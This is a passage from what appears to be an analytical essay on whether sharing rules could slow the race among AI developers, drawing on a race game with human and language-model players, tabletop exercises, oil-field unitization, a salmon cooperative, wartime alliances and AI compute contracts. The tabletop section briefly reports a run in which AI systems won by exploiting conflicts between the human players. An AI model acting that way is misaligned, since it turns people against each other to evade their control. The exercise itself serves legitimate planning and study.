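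The language models' choices also depended on different things. In a statistical model that predicted people's next choices, the rival's last move carried 48 percent of the weight and the gap between the players carried 14 percent, which again suggests that people were copying their rival more than reacting to falling behind. Claude Sonnet 5 resembled people in this respect. GPT-5-nano's choices depended most on the gap, and two Gemini models' choices depended most on the maximum risk.

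Instructions had a much larger effect than any of this. Pham and colleagues gave some models a persona, a sentence saying how willing the company's executive was to take risks. Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points from the most cautious persona to the boldest, depending on the model. An effect that large could easily hide the effect of a sharing rule.

How well the models understood the game is also unclear. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model that was not among the seven. It correctly answered 97 percent of questions about the rules, but only 22 percent about updating the state of the race and 17 percent about expected earnings. When the researchers presented the same game through different stories, its rate of Unsafe choices ranged from zero to about a third. A more capable model may understand the game better, but its choices are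 weak evidence about incentives until someone has tested its understanding.

### Three, four and five companies

Only the two OpenAI models played in larger races, and each race consisted of copies of the same model. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 16 percent of the time with three companies, 27 percent with four and 22 percent with five. GPT-5.4-nano stayed between 84 and 87 percent. Neither result matches race models such as Gan's, in which danger rises steadily with the number of rivals.

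This is a weak test, because the payoffs changed with the number of companies. In each round, the companies divided a benefit of 4 units, and playing Safe cost 1 unit. If everyone played Safe, each company earned 1 unit in a race of two, a third of a unit in a race of three and nothing in a race of four. In a race of five, each lost 0.2 units. There were also only ten races for each combination of model, risk and number of companies.

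A company's position in the race had a modest effect. With no persona, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead, and 33 percent when it was last. With the boldest personas the order reversed, to 63 percent when leading or tied and 50 percent when last. Pham and colleagues suspect that this is a selection effect, because a company that often chooses Unsafe tends to end up in front. The human data have the same problem, since a player's position partly results from earlier choices.

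A larger race has room for a coalition, but these companies could not make agreements. Each played for itself.

### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, people play governments or companies in an invented crisis and negotiate, so alliances can form without the organisers planning them. In Intelligence Rising, an early example about AI, players act for the United States, China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. Outsiders can ask to run the AI Futures Project's exercise, according to the project's *About Us* page.

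One participant in two runs of that exercise described an agreement that succeeded in the first run but failed in the second. In the first, a US government more worried about AI than the participant expects in reality led an international pause, which held, and the human players won. China was ready to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future gains, because the United States could otherwise have kept racing with a good chance of winning. China made a counterproposal but could not persuade even a trading partner such as Brazil to support it.

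In the second run, China was the worried side. It had less compute than the United States, which preferred to race, and China had nothing to offer it. The AI systems won, partly by exploiting conflicts between the humans.

In both runs, the side that could do best without an agreement decided whether there would be one, and in the first it could largely set the terms. A lab with a long lead might bargain in the same way and join a coalition only if it had privileges the other members lacked. But the two runs are weak evidence for this, because the organisers had decided beforehand how worried each government would be, and one person involved thought that China could have played more boldly. Exercises like these are useful for finding moves that planners had not considered, but not for estimating how often an alliance would fail, because different players might reach a different result from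 the same start.

Some exercises leave out bargaining between companies. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions at the research organisation RAND in which players formed a mock committee of the US National Security Council and recommended a government response to an AI crisis.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies compared two ways of dividing a coalition's gains with everything else held constant. The race game had no coalitions, and in the tabletop exercise the players set the shares by bargaining. The spoils experiment in Ethiopia did vary the division, but its participants faced no shared hazard.

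In the race game, dividing the gains differently could change the incentive to choose Unsafe. If the two companies agreed to split the 100 units equally whoever won, and the winner lost only its own earnings in a setback, the effect of a single Unsafe choice would change. With a 60 percent maximum, the choice that raised average earnings from 59 to 103 would instead lower them to 56. With a 10 percent maximum, it would still raise them, but by less than one unit.

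An experiment on coalitions could be simpler than the race game, with two teams of two people competing for 100 units. Each player starts with 40 units of their own. The researcher announces either that the winning team will split the prize equally or that one randomly chosen member will get 80 percent of it. Each player then decides once whether to rush. The team with more members rushing wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

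In half of the sessions, a player who rushes pays a fee. In the other half, rushing is free, but each player who rushes adds to the chance of a disaster that takes everything from all four players, including their own 40 units. The researcher records the highest fee, or the highest added chance of disaster, that each player will accept in order to rush.

If everyone else holds back, rushing turns an even chance of winning into a certain win. For a player with share s of the prize, this is worth 50 × s, which is the most a self-interested player would pay. In the disaster sessions, the player should accept an added chance of up to

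(50 × s) ÷ (100 × s + 40)

| Player's share of the team's prize | Highest fee | Highest added chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 10 | 17 percent |
| 50 percent | 25 | 28 percent |
| 80 percent | 40 | 33 percent |

A privileged member should pay 60 percent more than a member with an equal share, but accept only 20 percent more danger, because the disaster would destroy the larger share too. The same effect made privilege matter so little in the race models. If privileged players accepted far more danger than this, that would suggest a large share makes people bolder than their stakes justify.

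The design needs the 40 units because without them s cancels out of the formula. Every player should then accept an added chance of up to 50 percent, so the experiment could not detect an effect of the division on a self-interested player. For a lab, the 40 units correspond to whatever it would keep after losing the race, such as its existing customers.

Another version could give the larger share to whichever member rushed first. The race models predict that this rule would have a much stronger effect than a fixed unequal split. Repeated rounds would also show whether teammates copy each other's rushing, but they are better left for later because copying could make the effect of the shares harder to measure.

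Cost may be one reason nobody has run such a study. The four players in a contest affect each other, so each contest counts as one observation. If the effect were about as large as the difference between the 10 and 60 percent versions of the race game, roughly a third of a standard deviation, a study would need about 135 contests for each combination of division and risk by the usual statistical standards, or some 2,160 people in all. Language models could play for much less, but the researcher would first have to show that their choices depend on the shares and not on the wording of the story.

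## Profit pools and alliances outside AI

In a few industries, rivals have pooled their profits or changed how they divide them, and left records of what happened next. These cases lack the controls of an experiment, but the participants had their livelihoods or billions of dollars at stake, and the arrangements lasted for years.

### Owners above one oil field

In the United States, oil belongs to whoever brings it to the surface. When several companies lease land above the same reservoir, a well on one lease draws oil from under neighbouring leases, so each company drills quickly to avoid losing its own. This wastes both money and oil. Fast pumping releases the natural gas whose pressure pushes the oil up, and once the pressure drops, some of the oil stays in the ground. The companies can avoid this through "unitization", in which one company runs the whole field and the others take fixed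 shares of the output. No company can then raise its share by pumping faster. Total output can be two to five times what the companies would get by racing.

Despite the large gains from such agreements, units covering a whole reservoir produced only 38 percent of Oklahoma's oil and 20 percent of Texas's in 1975. The economists Steven Wiggins and Gary Libecap studied seven negotiations, which took between four and nine years. Five of the seven ended in units that covered only part of the field.

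Bargaining usually stalled over the shares. A lease's value depends on how much oil lies beneath it and how easily the oil flows, and nobody knows either for certain. Each owner also knows more about its own lease than the others do, and has an obvious reason to overstate its value. *Imperfect Information, Multilateral Bargaining, and Unitization*, an experiment modelled on oil-field negotiations, likewise finds that imperfect information undermines agreements.

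Owners may have had other reasons to refuse. Mohan and Goorha argue in *Competition and Unitization in Oil Extraction* (2011) that a unit agreement cannot cover every future decision and may leave too many owners able to block one. An owner who expects years of deadlock might sensibly prefer the race. State laws also differed. *Land Tenure Patterns and Unitization* describes Oklahoma's statute on these agreements as the most liberal of any major oil state's and Texas's as the most restrictive, so the gap between 38 and 20 percent cannot be attributed to the difficulty of bargaining alone.

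Even after owners agree on shares of the oil, they can disagree about how to run the field if they don't divide the costs in the same proportions. Suppose new wells would cost 60 and bring up extra oil worth 90. An owner with 30 percent of both the oil and the costs gains 9 and votes for the wells. If it had to pay half the costs, it would lose 3 and vote against them. If it paid only 10 percent, it would gain as long as the wells cost less than 270, even though the group would lose money if they cost more than 90.

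Most oil companies seem to have understood this. Of 60 unit agreements from the United States and Canada, 47 set each owner's share of costs equal to its share of output at any given time. In 19 of these, the shares changed when the field's natural pressure ran low and the operator began to inject water or gas. An owner with a larger share in the later stage would want that stage to start early, so in at least 18 of the 19, the owners agreed in advance to tie the change to a measurement, such as the ratio of gas to oil coming out of the wells.

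Nearly all the agreements that failed the test were for fields where some owners held mostly oil and others mostly gas. In 14 of the 60 agreements, the owners negotiated separate shares for oil and gas, and only one of those 14 matched costs to output across the whole field. *Regulatory Remedies to the Common Pool* (Smith and Libecap, 2001) examines why voluntary agreements may not prevent waste in such fields.

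### Oil against gas at Prudhoe Bay

Prudhoe Bay, on the north coast of Alaska, is the largest oil field in North America. The state required the companies with leases there to develop it as a unit, according to Petroleum News' *40 Years at Prudhoe Bay* (2008). They began negotiating in 1969 and signed in 1977. No pipeline could carry the field's gas to market, so they never agreed on what the gas was worth compared with the oil, and settled for separate shares in each.

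An example with invented values shows how this divided them. Under the first plan, the operators pump gas back underground. They gain extra oil worth 100 but give up gas sales worth 60. Under the second, they sell gas worth 100 but lose oil worth 120 because the pressure falls. The shares in the table are real.

| Owner | Share of oil | Share of gas | Result of reinjecting gas | Result of selling gas |
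|---|---|---|---|---|
| BP | 51 percent | 14 percent | +42.6 | −47.2 |
| Exxon | 22 percent | 42 percent | −3.2 | +15.6 |
| ARCO | 22 percent | 42 percent | −3.2 | +15.6 |
| Small holders | 5 percent | 2 percent | +3.8 | −4.0 |
| Whole field | 100 percent | 100 percent | +40.0 | −20.0 |

Exxon and ARCO would oppose a plan that makes the field more valuable and support one that makes it less valuable. The owners foresaw this conflict and wrote trades into the agreement to balance it. James Smith, an economist who studied the field for Alaska's oil and gas regulator, thought the trades had worked in the first phase of development but had broken down by the mid-1980s (Nelson 2000, *Early trades created two participating areas at Prudhoe*). Their terms were fixed, while prices, costs and the reservoir kept changing.

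In February 1995, the field's owners were arguing over natural gas liquids, light fuels that they could mix into the oil they sold. BP wanted to use the gas to make a fluid that helps recover more oil when pumped underground. ARCO, which ran the eastern half of the field, began mixing more liquids into its oil. BP, which ran the western half, cut its own by the same amount, and did so again when ARCO added more. BP then asked a court for permission to build a pipeline solely to keep its oil separate from ARCO's. BP estimated that ARCO's plan would have lost 60 to 80 million barrels. BP wasn't neutral, but the two companies were clearly spending money to undo each other's work.

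The shares changed in 2000 because of a dispute that had little to do with the reservoir. Phillips Petroleum had agreed to buy ARCO's Alaskan business, and ExxonMobil sued to stop the sale, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *BP Amoco, ExxonMobil, Phillips realign Alaska interests*. To settle, the three companies replaced each company's separate shares with a single percentage of the whole field. ExxonMobil took 36.8 percent, Phillips 36.5 and BP 26.7, and BP became the only operator. With these shares, all three would gain from the first plan in the example and lose from the second.

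Smith had argued earlier that the owners avoided a single division because they did not want to risk their entire stake in one proceeding. The 2000 settlement gave them more to trade. BP Amoco said that ExxonMobil and Phillips would each receive about 30,000 more barrels a day, while BP would get more of the gas and a larger interest in another field. A small owner could still hold out. Petroleum News reported that ChevronTexaco, whose predecessors each held less than 1 percent, was the last to sign because it thought the first offer was too low.

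Spending on new projects in the Prudhoe Bay area rose from $300 million in 2000 to $425 million in 2001. A manager quoted by Petroleum News attributed the increase partly to the owners' "common economic interests", but this is only one year's budget and there are other explanations. Petroleum News also reported that BP expected a single operator to save the field's owners about $100 million a year, which would have made more projects worthwhile whatever the shares were. The Oil & Gas Journal's *Alaska Update* reports that BP and ARCO had been combining drilling and warehousing since the early 1990s to save money. Oil prices had also recovered from their 1998 low. The owners' quarrels under separate shares are therefore better evidence about sharing rules than the investment that followed.

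Phillips's chairman expected development to go more smoothly, and perhaps more quickly, once the owners' interests matched. Fixed shares in a common field stop owners from racing each other to pump it dry, but also make them more willing to invest together. Münster's model predicts the same willingness in groups that settle their internal conflicts and turn to competing with outsiders. An AI coalition that stopped arguing about its shares might therefore release more products and release them sooner.

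State pressure helped bring the Prudhoe Bay owners together, but such pressure has limits. Smith and Libecap (2001), in *The Economic Evolution of Petroleum Property Rights in the United States*, argue that forcing owners to unitize may not always leave them better off. At Prudhoe Bay, the state could require the owners to form a unit, but they still chose a division that set them against each other for two decades.

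### Equal shares at Chignik

Wild salmon, like oil, belong to whoever captures them. At Chignik, in southwestern Alaska, about 100 people hold permits to net the sockeye salmon that return to a single river each summer. Their catch was worth more than $25 million a year at its peak in the late 1980s, but averaged $5 million a year between 2002 and 2005. As incomes fell, some of the fishers proposed that a few boats fish on behalf of everyone. According to Knapp's *The Chignik Salmon Cooperative*, their first attempt failed because they disagreed about how to divide the profits. The most successful fishers wanted shares based on past catches, and the others wanted equal shares.

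In 2002, Alaska's Board of Fisheries worked around the disagreement by letting any permit holder join a cooperative that split its profits equally. The cooperative could catch 0.9 percent of the season's fish for each member, or 1 percent if 85 or more people joined. The other permit holders competed for the rest and fished at different times from the cooperative.

| Year | Members | Independents | Allocation per member | Average per independent |
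|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2002 | 77 | 22 | 0.90 percent | 1.40 percent |
| 2003 | 77 | 24 | 0.90 percent | 1.28 percent |
| 2004 | 87 | 13 | 1.00 percent | 1.00 percent |
| 2005 | 76 | 23 | 0.90 percent | 1.37 percent |

The cooperative hired about 20 of its members to do the fishing. In 2002, it paid $47,000 to each member who fished all season, and they paid their crews out of that. Every member, including those who stayed at home, also received a $28,000 share of the profits.

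In the group contest models, an equal split slows a coalition because members leave the effort to each other. At Chignik, the equal split was meant to have this effect, because the fishery had too many boats and an equal share gave most owners a reason to keep theirs ashore. The members who did fish worked under contract, so the cooperative did not have to rely on their share of the profits to motivate them. An AI coalition could likewise pay a lab for agreed work and divide the profits by some other rule.

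Fishing became much calmer under the cooperative. In the old competitive fishery, a crew might set its net four or five times on a rising tide and take 200 to 300 fish each time, because any fish it left would go to someone else. A crew fishing for the cooperative could wait until low tide concentrated the salmon in a narrow channel, then catch 3,000 to 5,000 in one haul. State managers, who need enough fish to escape upriver and spawn, could ask the cooperative for a particular number and get it. The cooperative also handled the fish more gently, which improved their quality.

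On days with similar catches, the average number of boats also fell, from 46 in 1997 and 1998 to 16 for the cooperative in 2002 and 2003. But the independents, who were still racing each other, used only about 17 boats on such days because so few of them were left. The drop therefore reflects how many people could fish at one time as much as how they divided the profits. The change in how each crew fished is better evidence of the effect of sharing profits, since waiting for low tide makes sense only if nobody else can take the fish first.

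Knapp estimates that in 2002 the cooperative kept 44 boats ashore, which saved insurance, fuel and repair costs equal to 26 percent of the value of the whole fishery's catch. This assumes that 85 boats would have fished without the cooperative, but only 48 fished in 2006, after it had ended. If only 48 would have fished in 2002, the cooperative kept seven ashore, and the saving was about 4 percent. The true figure is probably between the two, because some owners stayed out in 2006 to avoid repairing boats that had been idle for four years.

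### The fishers who stayed out

The equal split mainly attracted people who expected to earn little on their own. Assuming Knapp's average costs, an independent with an average catch in 2002 would have made a profit of about $14,000, half of what a member received for staying at home. One who caught twice as much would have made about $57,000. The independents' past catches were higher, on average, than the members'. If AI labs chose the same way, the labs with the most to gain from racing would be the least likely to join a coalition with equal shares.

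The number of members also affected permit holders who didn't join. Under the 2002 rules, if 84 of 100 permit holders had joined, the other 16 would have averaged 1.53 percent of the catch each. One more member would have cut that to 1 percent. In 2004 membership passed 85, and the nonmembers' average fell from 1.28 to 1 percent. Knapp thinks this was probably below what they had caught before the cooperative existed.

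The state had reserved most of the catch for the cooperative, so an independent with a faster boat could take fish only from other independents. The share of the total catch taken inside the lagoon rose from 62 to 94 percent, partly because short fishing periods left independents little time to search farther out. A short season was also riskier for them, since an engine failure could cost a boat much more of its yearly income.

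Some of the independents went to court instead. Michael Grunert, one of the highest earners, sued with one other permit holder in 2002. They lost at first, but in 2005 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that the cooperative conflicted with a law reserving permits for people who fish. The Board of Fisheries tried to save the cooperative by requiring each member to make at least ten deliveries a season, but the court rejected that too. In *State v. Grunert*, Justice Eastaugh (2006) explained that a member who made ten deliveries would still receive the same profit as one who made more, and so would benefit from other people's work. The equal split was the main legal problem. The court said that the state legislature could authorise such a cooperative, but it had not done so by the time Knapp wrote.

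The cooperative controlled nearly 70 percent of the catch and sold almost all of it to one of the two local processing companies. The other, Trident, closed its Chignik plant after two seasons and supported the political campaign against the cooperative. Members held back on the water, but they used their combined size to bargain hard with suppliers and customers. A coalition of labs that slowed its releases could bargain the same way with cloud companies or business customers, and make enemies who would help bring it down.

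### Learning races between partners

Oil companies and salmon fishers pool things they can count, but partners in technology alliances also pool knowledge, which a partner can keep when the alliance ends. In 1998, the management scholars Tarun Khanna, Ranjay Gulati and Nitin Nohria argued that partners have a reason to enter a "learning race", in which each tries to absorb the other's knowledge first, when the private benefits of using that knowledge in other businesses are large compared with the common benefits of the alliance.

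Suppose staying in an alliance costs each of two labs 8 a year in staff and exposed secrets. If the joint product earns each lab 12 a year, both want to stay even after they have learned all they can from each other. If it earns each only 5, each loses 3 a year and stays only to learn. The lab that finishes first then leaves, and its partner has learned only half of what it wanted. Each lab would therefore assign its best engineers to learning and be careful about what it teaches. This race to learn would end if each lab earned more than 8 from the joint product. Dividing the current total of 10 differently would not end it, because at least one lab would still earn less than its costs.

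Khanna and colleagues also explain why the two sides may behave differently. A company with many businesses outside the alliance can use what it learns in more places, so its private benefits tend to be larger. If a cloud company with dozens of products and a lab with one product split their joint revenue equally, the cloud company may still gain more from learning quickly and leaving.

NUMMI, a California car factory that General Motors and Toyota opened in 1984 and owned equally, is an example of an alliance formed for learning. Toyota wanted to learn how to run its production system with American workers and suppliers, and General Motors wanted to learn the system itself. Toyota was building cars at its own plant in Kentucky by 1988, while General Motors took many more years to spread the lessons to its other factories.

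Toyota stayed in the partnership after it had learned what it needed, and the partnership lasted until General Motors withdrew during its bankruptcy in 2009. The factory made cars for both companies, so both still benefited from staying, as the theory would suggest. But equal ownership can't explain why Toyota learned faster than General Motors. Toyota had to adapt a system it already understood, whereas General Motors had to change the habits of a huge organisation.

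In a learning race, partners in an alliance hurry to learn from each other, but they don't necessarily release products sooner. The race affects deployment later, when a partner that has learned enough becomes an independent rival with a better product. A lab that expects this has a reason to launch before its partner can.

### Spoils and promises in war

States that fight on the same side also have to divide what they win, but most statistical research on alliances examines what members promise to do rather than what they will receive. Brett Ashley Leeds (2003) compared alliance treaties with disputes between states from 1816 to 1944. A state was more likely to start a dispute if its allies had promised to join an attack or stay neutral, and less likely if its target's allies had promised to defend the target. Jesse Johnson and Leeds later found that defence pacts discouraged attacks on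 their members without making the members more aggressive.

A government that already wants a war will look for allies who promise to join it, so the first result may partly reflect existing war plans rather than the effect of the treaty. Even so, a promise to help a member only if it is attacked appears to work differently from a promise to help with any war a member starts. A developer coalition's equivalent of the defensive promise would be to share compute or money with a member that loses customers because it waited, but not with one that launched early.

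Italy's entry into the First World War shows how a promised share can draw in a new member. Italy was neutral when the war began, and Austria-Hungary offered it some territory to remain so. In April 1915, Britain, France and Russia secretly offered it much more, including Trieste and part of Dalmatia, if it joined them within a month. Italy declared war on Austria-Hungary in May. Nationalist feeling at home also favored war, and Italy's leaders may have been choosing the side they expected to win. After the war, Italy received most of the promised land but was denied most of the part in Dalmatia, and resentment over this troubled its politics for years.

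The Balkan League fell out over how to divide its gains much sooner. In 1912, Serbia, Bulgaria, Greece and Montenegro attacked the Ottoman Empire. Serbia and Bulgaria had signed a secret treaty dividing Macedonia, except for one disputed zone that the Russian tsar would assign later. Greece and Bulgaria had not agreed on how to divide any territory. Both sent troops to take the port of Salonica, and the Greek army got there just before a Bulgarian division. When the larger European powers denied Serbia the Adriatic coast it had hoped for, Serbia refused to give up Macedonian land that the treaty had assigned to Bulgaria. In June 1913, Bulgaria attacked its former allies and lost much of what it had gained.

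The race to Salonica is the clearest case here of allies hurrying because they had no rule for sharing the gains. As in the race model with three labs, a member speeds up when arriving first increases its share. The league also fought the first war quickly and successfully despite its vague terms. Its members seem to have fought harder because each could claim whatever land its army occupied, whereas allies in the contest models hold back against the outsider when they expect a fight over the spoils. Vague terms may speed a coalition up if members can seize part of the prize during the contest, and slow it down if they can't. AI companies can, because a lab keeps many of the customers it signs up first.

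### From oil and salmon to AI

The members at Chignik could safely wait to fish because the state had reserved fish for them. Owners of a fully unitized oil field can also wait without losing oil to others. No authority reserves part of the AI market for labs that hold back, so an outsider can take customers from a cautious coalition. AI companies are more like the oil owners in a partial unit, whose neighbours outside the unit keep pumping. Equal shares may remove the members' reasons to race each other, but they may still fear losing customers to outsiders.

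The difficulty of agreeing on shares probably carries over to AI better, and may be worse there. Oil companies argued for years about reserves that engineers could at least estimate. Labs would have to value research that may lead nowhere and products that don't exist yet. They might be tempted to settle for different shares in each product, as the Prudhoe Bay owners did with oil and gas. A lab that earns mostly from subscriptions would then disagree with a partner that earns mostly from renting out chips about which customers to serve first.

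Oil and fishing agreements also rely on measurements that AI companies lack. Partners can count barrels and salmon, and can tie a change in shares to the amount of gas in a well. AI companies can observe a lab's release date just as easily, but not how careful the lab was beforehand. A contract could delay a launch by a month without ensuring that the lab spent the month testing.

Haste did limited damage in these industries. Oil owners who pumped too fast lost their own oil. At Chignik, fishing too hard could have damaged future salmon runs, but state managers could close the season on any day when too few fish were reaching the river. These cases therefore provide much evidence about how people respond to a share of the profits, but very little about how they would weigh those profits against a disaster that harmed people outside the agreement.

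## Revenue, equity and compute contracts between AI companies

AI companies divide revenue from products they have yet to build, often with partners that sell competing products, whereas the owners at Prudhoe Bay divided oil that was already in the ground. AI companies rarely publish a whole contract, but Anthropic and SpaceX had to describe their largest commitments before selling shares to the public in 2026. Their filings, company announcements and press reports give the main terms of several arrangements.

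### Microsoft's share of OpenAI

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in 2019. It now takes a percentage of OpenAI's revenue, owns about 24 percent of the company, and rents it computers through the Azure cloud service. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue in the three months to September 2026, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total. Microsoft has not said how much of this came from the revenue share and how much from Azure, according to appgefahren's *Microsoft*, and OpenAI still owed it $7.2 billion for earlier transactions. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) finds that most of Microsoft's AI revenue comes from OpenAI.

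In January 2025, Microsoft expected the main terms of its partnership with OpenAI to last until 2030 (Microsoft, 2025). The two companies changed them that October (Microsoft, 2025) and again in April 2026 (Microsoft, 2026).

| Term | From October 2025 | Since April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue share that OpenAI pays | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Revenue share that Microsoft pays | 20 percent of its sales of OpenAI's models on Azure | None |
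| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, not exclusive |
| Microsoft's access to research methods | Until AGI or 2030 | Ending, except for what Microsoft needs to sell products |
| Where OpenAI sells access to its models for use in other software | Azure only, until AGI | Any cloud, but Azure first |
| Microsoft's stake | About 27 percent | About 24 percent by September 2026 |

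OpenAI and Microsoft have not published the share of revenue that OpenAI pays Microsoft, but a source told CNBC that it remains 20 percent, according to Quartz (2026). The Irish Times' *OpenAI and Microsoft loosen ties in revised AI deal* (2026) reports that Microsoft collects this share even when OpenAI sells through rival clouds.

The revenue share discourages some kinds of deployment because OpenAI pays it even on unprofitable sales. If a service sells for 100 and costs 85 to provide, OpenAI would earn 15 without the revenue share but loses 5 after paying Microsoft 20. OpenAI therefore has less reason to rush out cheap services to win customers, though Microsoft would collect its 20 even if OpenAI lost money.

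A cap on these payments weakens that restraint. AI Magazine's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn in New Deal* relays a report by The Information that total payments are capped at $38 billion, saving OpenAI an estimated $97 billion through 2030. If both figures cover the same years, OpenAI would otherwise have owed $135 billion on revenue of $675 billion, and it will reach the cap after the first $190 billion of revenue. If OpenAI expects to reach the cap, it gives up very little on an extra sale, because whatever it pays Microsoft this year reduces what it owes later. Extra sales are therefore worth more to OpenAI, while Microsoft gains from them mainly through its OpenAI shares and Azure.

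A source told The Irish Times that the cap was probably annual, but Microsoft calls it a total cap. Under an annual cap, OpenAI would keep all the revenue from an extra sale only in years when its sales were high enough to reach the cap.

### A division that depended on AGI

Until April 2026, OpenAI's and Microsoft's shares of the gains also depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI, which they defined as a "highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work". Under an earlier version of the AGI clause, OpenAI could cut Microsoft off from its technology by declaring that it had reached AGI. OpenAI might have gained from declaring AGI early, even if it built nothing sooner.

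The October 2025 restructuring required an independent panel to verify any declaration of AGI. It also extended Microsoft's licence to models built after AGI. But verification would still have ended the revenue share, Microsoft's exclusive rights and its access to OpenAI's research methods.

The panel made it harder for OpenAI to falsely claim it had reached AGI, but OpenAI still had a financial incentive to get there quickly. If it were selling $100 billion a year, reaching AGI a year sooner would let it keep another $20 billion. Rewarding the partner that arrived first had a similar effect in the AI race model. OpenAI's incentive was weaker, since it would have kept 80 percent of its revenue anyway, and it had many other reasons to want AGI early.

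Oil companies that planned to change their shares during a field's life nearly always tied the change to something an engineer could measure. Nobody can measure AGI that way, so the panel would have had to make a judgement worth billions of dollars to either side. The April amendment avoids this problem by continuing the payments "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". A person familiar with Microsoft's position told The Irish Times that the company gave up exclusivity in return for certainty.

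The amendment therefore reduced OpenAI's incentive to reach AGI by a particular date, but the cap lets it gain more from each additional sale.

It also began phasing out the transfer of OpenAI's most advanced research to Microsoft. In Gan's model, keeping research private gave labs more reason to race, and Microsoft and OpenAI may be moving in that direction. The October terms had already freed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone or with others. They limited the computing power Microsoft could use if it built on OpenAI's technology before AGI, but the limit was far above what leading models then needed, so it was unlikely to slow Microsoft soon.

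### Anthropic and its cloud suppliers

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, buys most of its compute from companies that also invest in it, compete with it and resell its products. It described these arrangements in its S-1, the registration statement a US company files before selling shares to the public. The company filed *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on November 17, two days before its shares began trading.

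Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, reports that Anthropic must pay Google at least $121.3 billion, Amazon $110 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion. Anthropic owes these amounts whether or not it uses the capacity, but pays only as the suppliers deliver that capacity.

Mint's *Explained* reports that the Amazon contract runs through April 2036 and that if Anthropic spends less than $110 billion, it must pay the difference. Anthropic can't cancel unless Amazon commits a serious breach. Amazon has invested $13 billion since 2023, may invest another $20 billion, and holds $6.2 billion in notes that can convert into shares. Its stake can't exceed 12 percent and carries no votes, board seat or right to observe board meetings.

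Google's parent company, Alphabet, has an option to buy up to $10 billion of Anthropic's shares at the public offering price. Google has also offered Anthropic up to $20 billion in financing, according to UA.News' *Anthropic commits to spend up to $567 billion on computing capacity*.

These suppliers gain from faster deployment. Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Azure brought Anthropic 48 percent of its revenue in the first half of 2026, and they take a fee for reselling its models. They also earn more if Anthropic needs more compute than its contracted minimum, and Amazon's stake becomes more valuable. If a launch fails, Amazon still has a contract for $110 billion, so it risks less than Anthropic does unless the failure leaves Anthropic unable to pay. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, notes that some of the companies collecting these payments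 are also Anthropic's lenders, so they could lose as creditors even where the supply contract protects them.

Estimates of Anthropic's total commitments vary widely. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* cites a Reuters figure of $518 billion from an early confidential prospectus, about 80 percent of it non-cancellable or payable regardless of use. MarketWatch counted $807 billion by including spending that may never happen. Anthropic's amended filing of November 10 disclosed about $900.9 billion. The $276.2 billion in minimum payments to the three cloud companies is a better guide than this largest figure to how much Anthropic would owe if it slowed down, although it leaves out Anthropic's equipment leases.

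### Renting chips from a competitor

SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, owns SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), whose Grok models compete with Anthropic's Claude. In February 2026, Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil". Three months later, Anthropic announced that it would rent all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Memphis with more than 220,000 Nvidia chips.

Anthropic originally agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in total, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026), which cites SpaceX's filing. Either company could end the contract with 90 days' notice. Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO* quotes Musk describing the deal as a 180-day lease that either company could then cancel.

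The companies had expanded the deal several times by October. IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* reports from Anthropic's filing that payments could now reach $120.5 billion by 2029, at about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX delivers all the capacity. The non-cancellable periods end in January and March 2027, after which either side can again end the contracts with 90 days' notice. Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026) calculates that the contracts could end as early as late April and late June 2027.

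At the full monthly rate, 90 days' notice costs Anthropic about $9.3 billion, or 8 percent of the maximum, which is a small commitment compared with its cloud contracts. But SpaceX can also end the contract on 90 days' notice and take back the chips, so Anthropic can't be sure of having them for long. That gives a lab in its position a reason to train its next model quickly, while it still has the compute.

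SpaceX would lose a great deal by cancelling, because one month's rent roughly equals the $3.2 billion its AI business earned in all of 2025. SpaceX attributed 34.5 percent of its third-quarter 2026 revenue to a single unnamed customer, which Bloomberg's source identified as Anthropic. SpaceX receives a fixed rent and no percentage of Claude's sales, so it gains from a faster launch only if Anthropic then rents more or is more likely to stay.

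SpaceX's rental of compute to Anthropic may do little to slow the overall race, because it probably moves research from one lab to another more than it reduces the total. xAI built Colossus 1 to train Grok, so SpaceX has given up compute it could have used for its own models. But SpaceX said in its filing (quoted in Willison, 2026) that it was training Grok 5 at its other site, Colossus II, while renting some of that site to Anthropic. Anthropic used at least 66 percent of its compute for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026.

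### Payments tied to capacity

Some companies provide a developer with money or shares in stages as it adds computing capacity. Amazon has agreed to lend Anthropic up to $15 billion in instalments of $5 billion, each tied to a target for computing capacity. In October 2025, the chip company AMD gave OpenAI warrants to buy up to 160 million AMD shares for one cent each. The warrants vest in stages as OpenAI installs up to six gigawatts of AMD chips. A month earlier, Nvidia had announced a similar plan to invest up to $100 billion as OpenAI installed at least ten gigawatts of Nvidia systems, but this was only a letter of intent.

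"Deployed capacity" in such agreements means working chips, so a lab could meet the target without releasing a model. The payments therefore encourage construction directly, and release only indirectly. Suppose new capacity costs 50 and a lab expects to earn 45 from it. The lab would not build it without the agreement, but would with a payment worth 10. Once it has paid for the chips, it compares the income from a new product only with the remaining costs of running it. It may then launch a product that would not have justified buying the chips.

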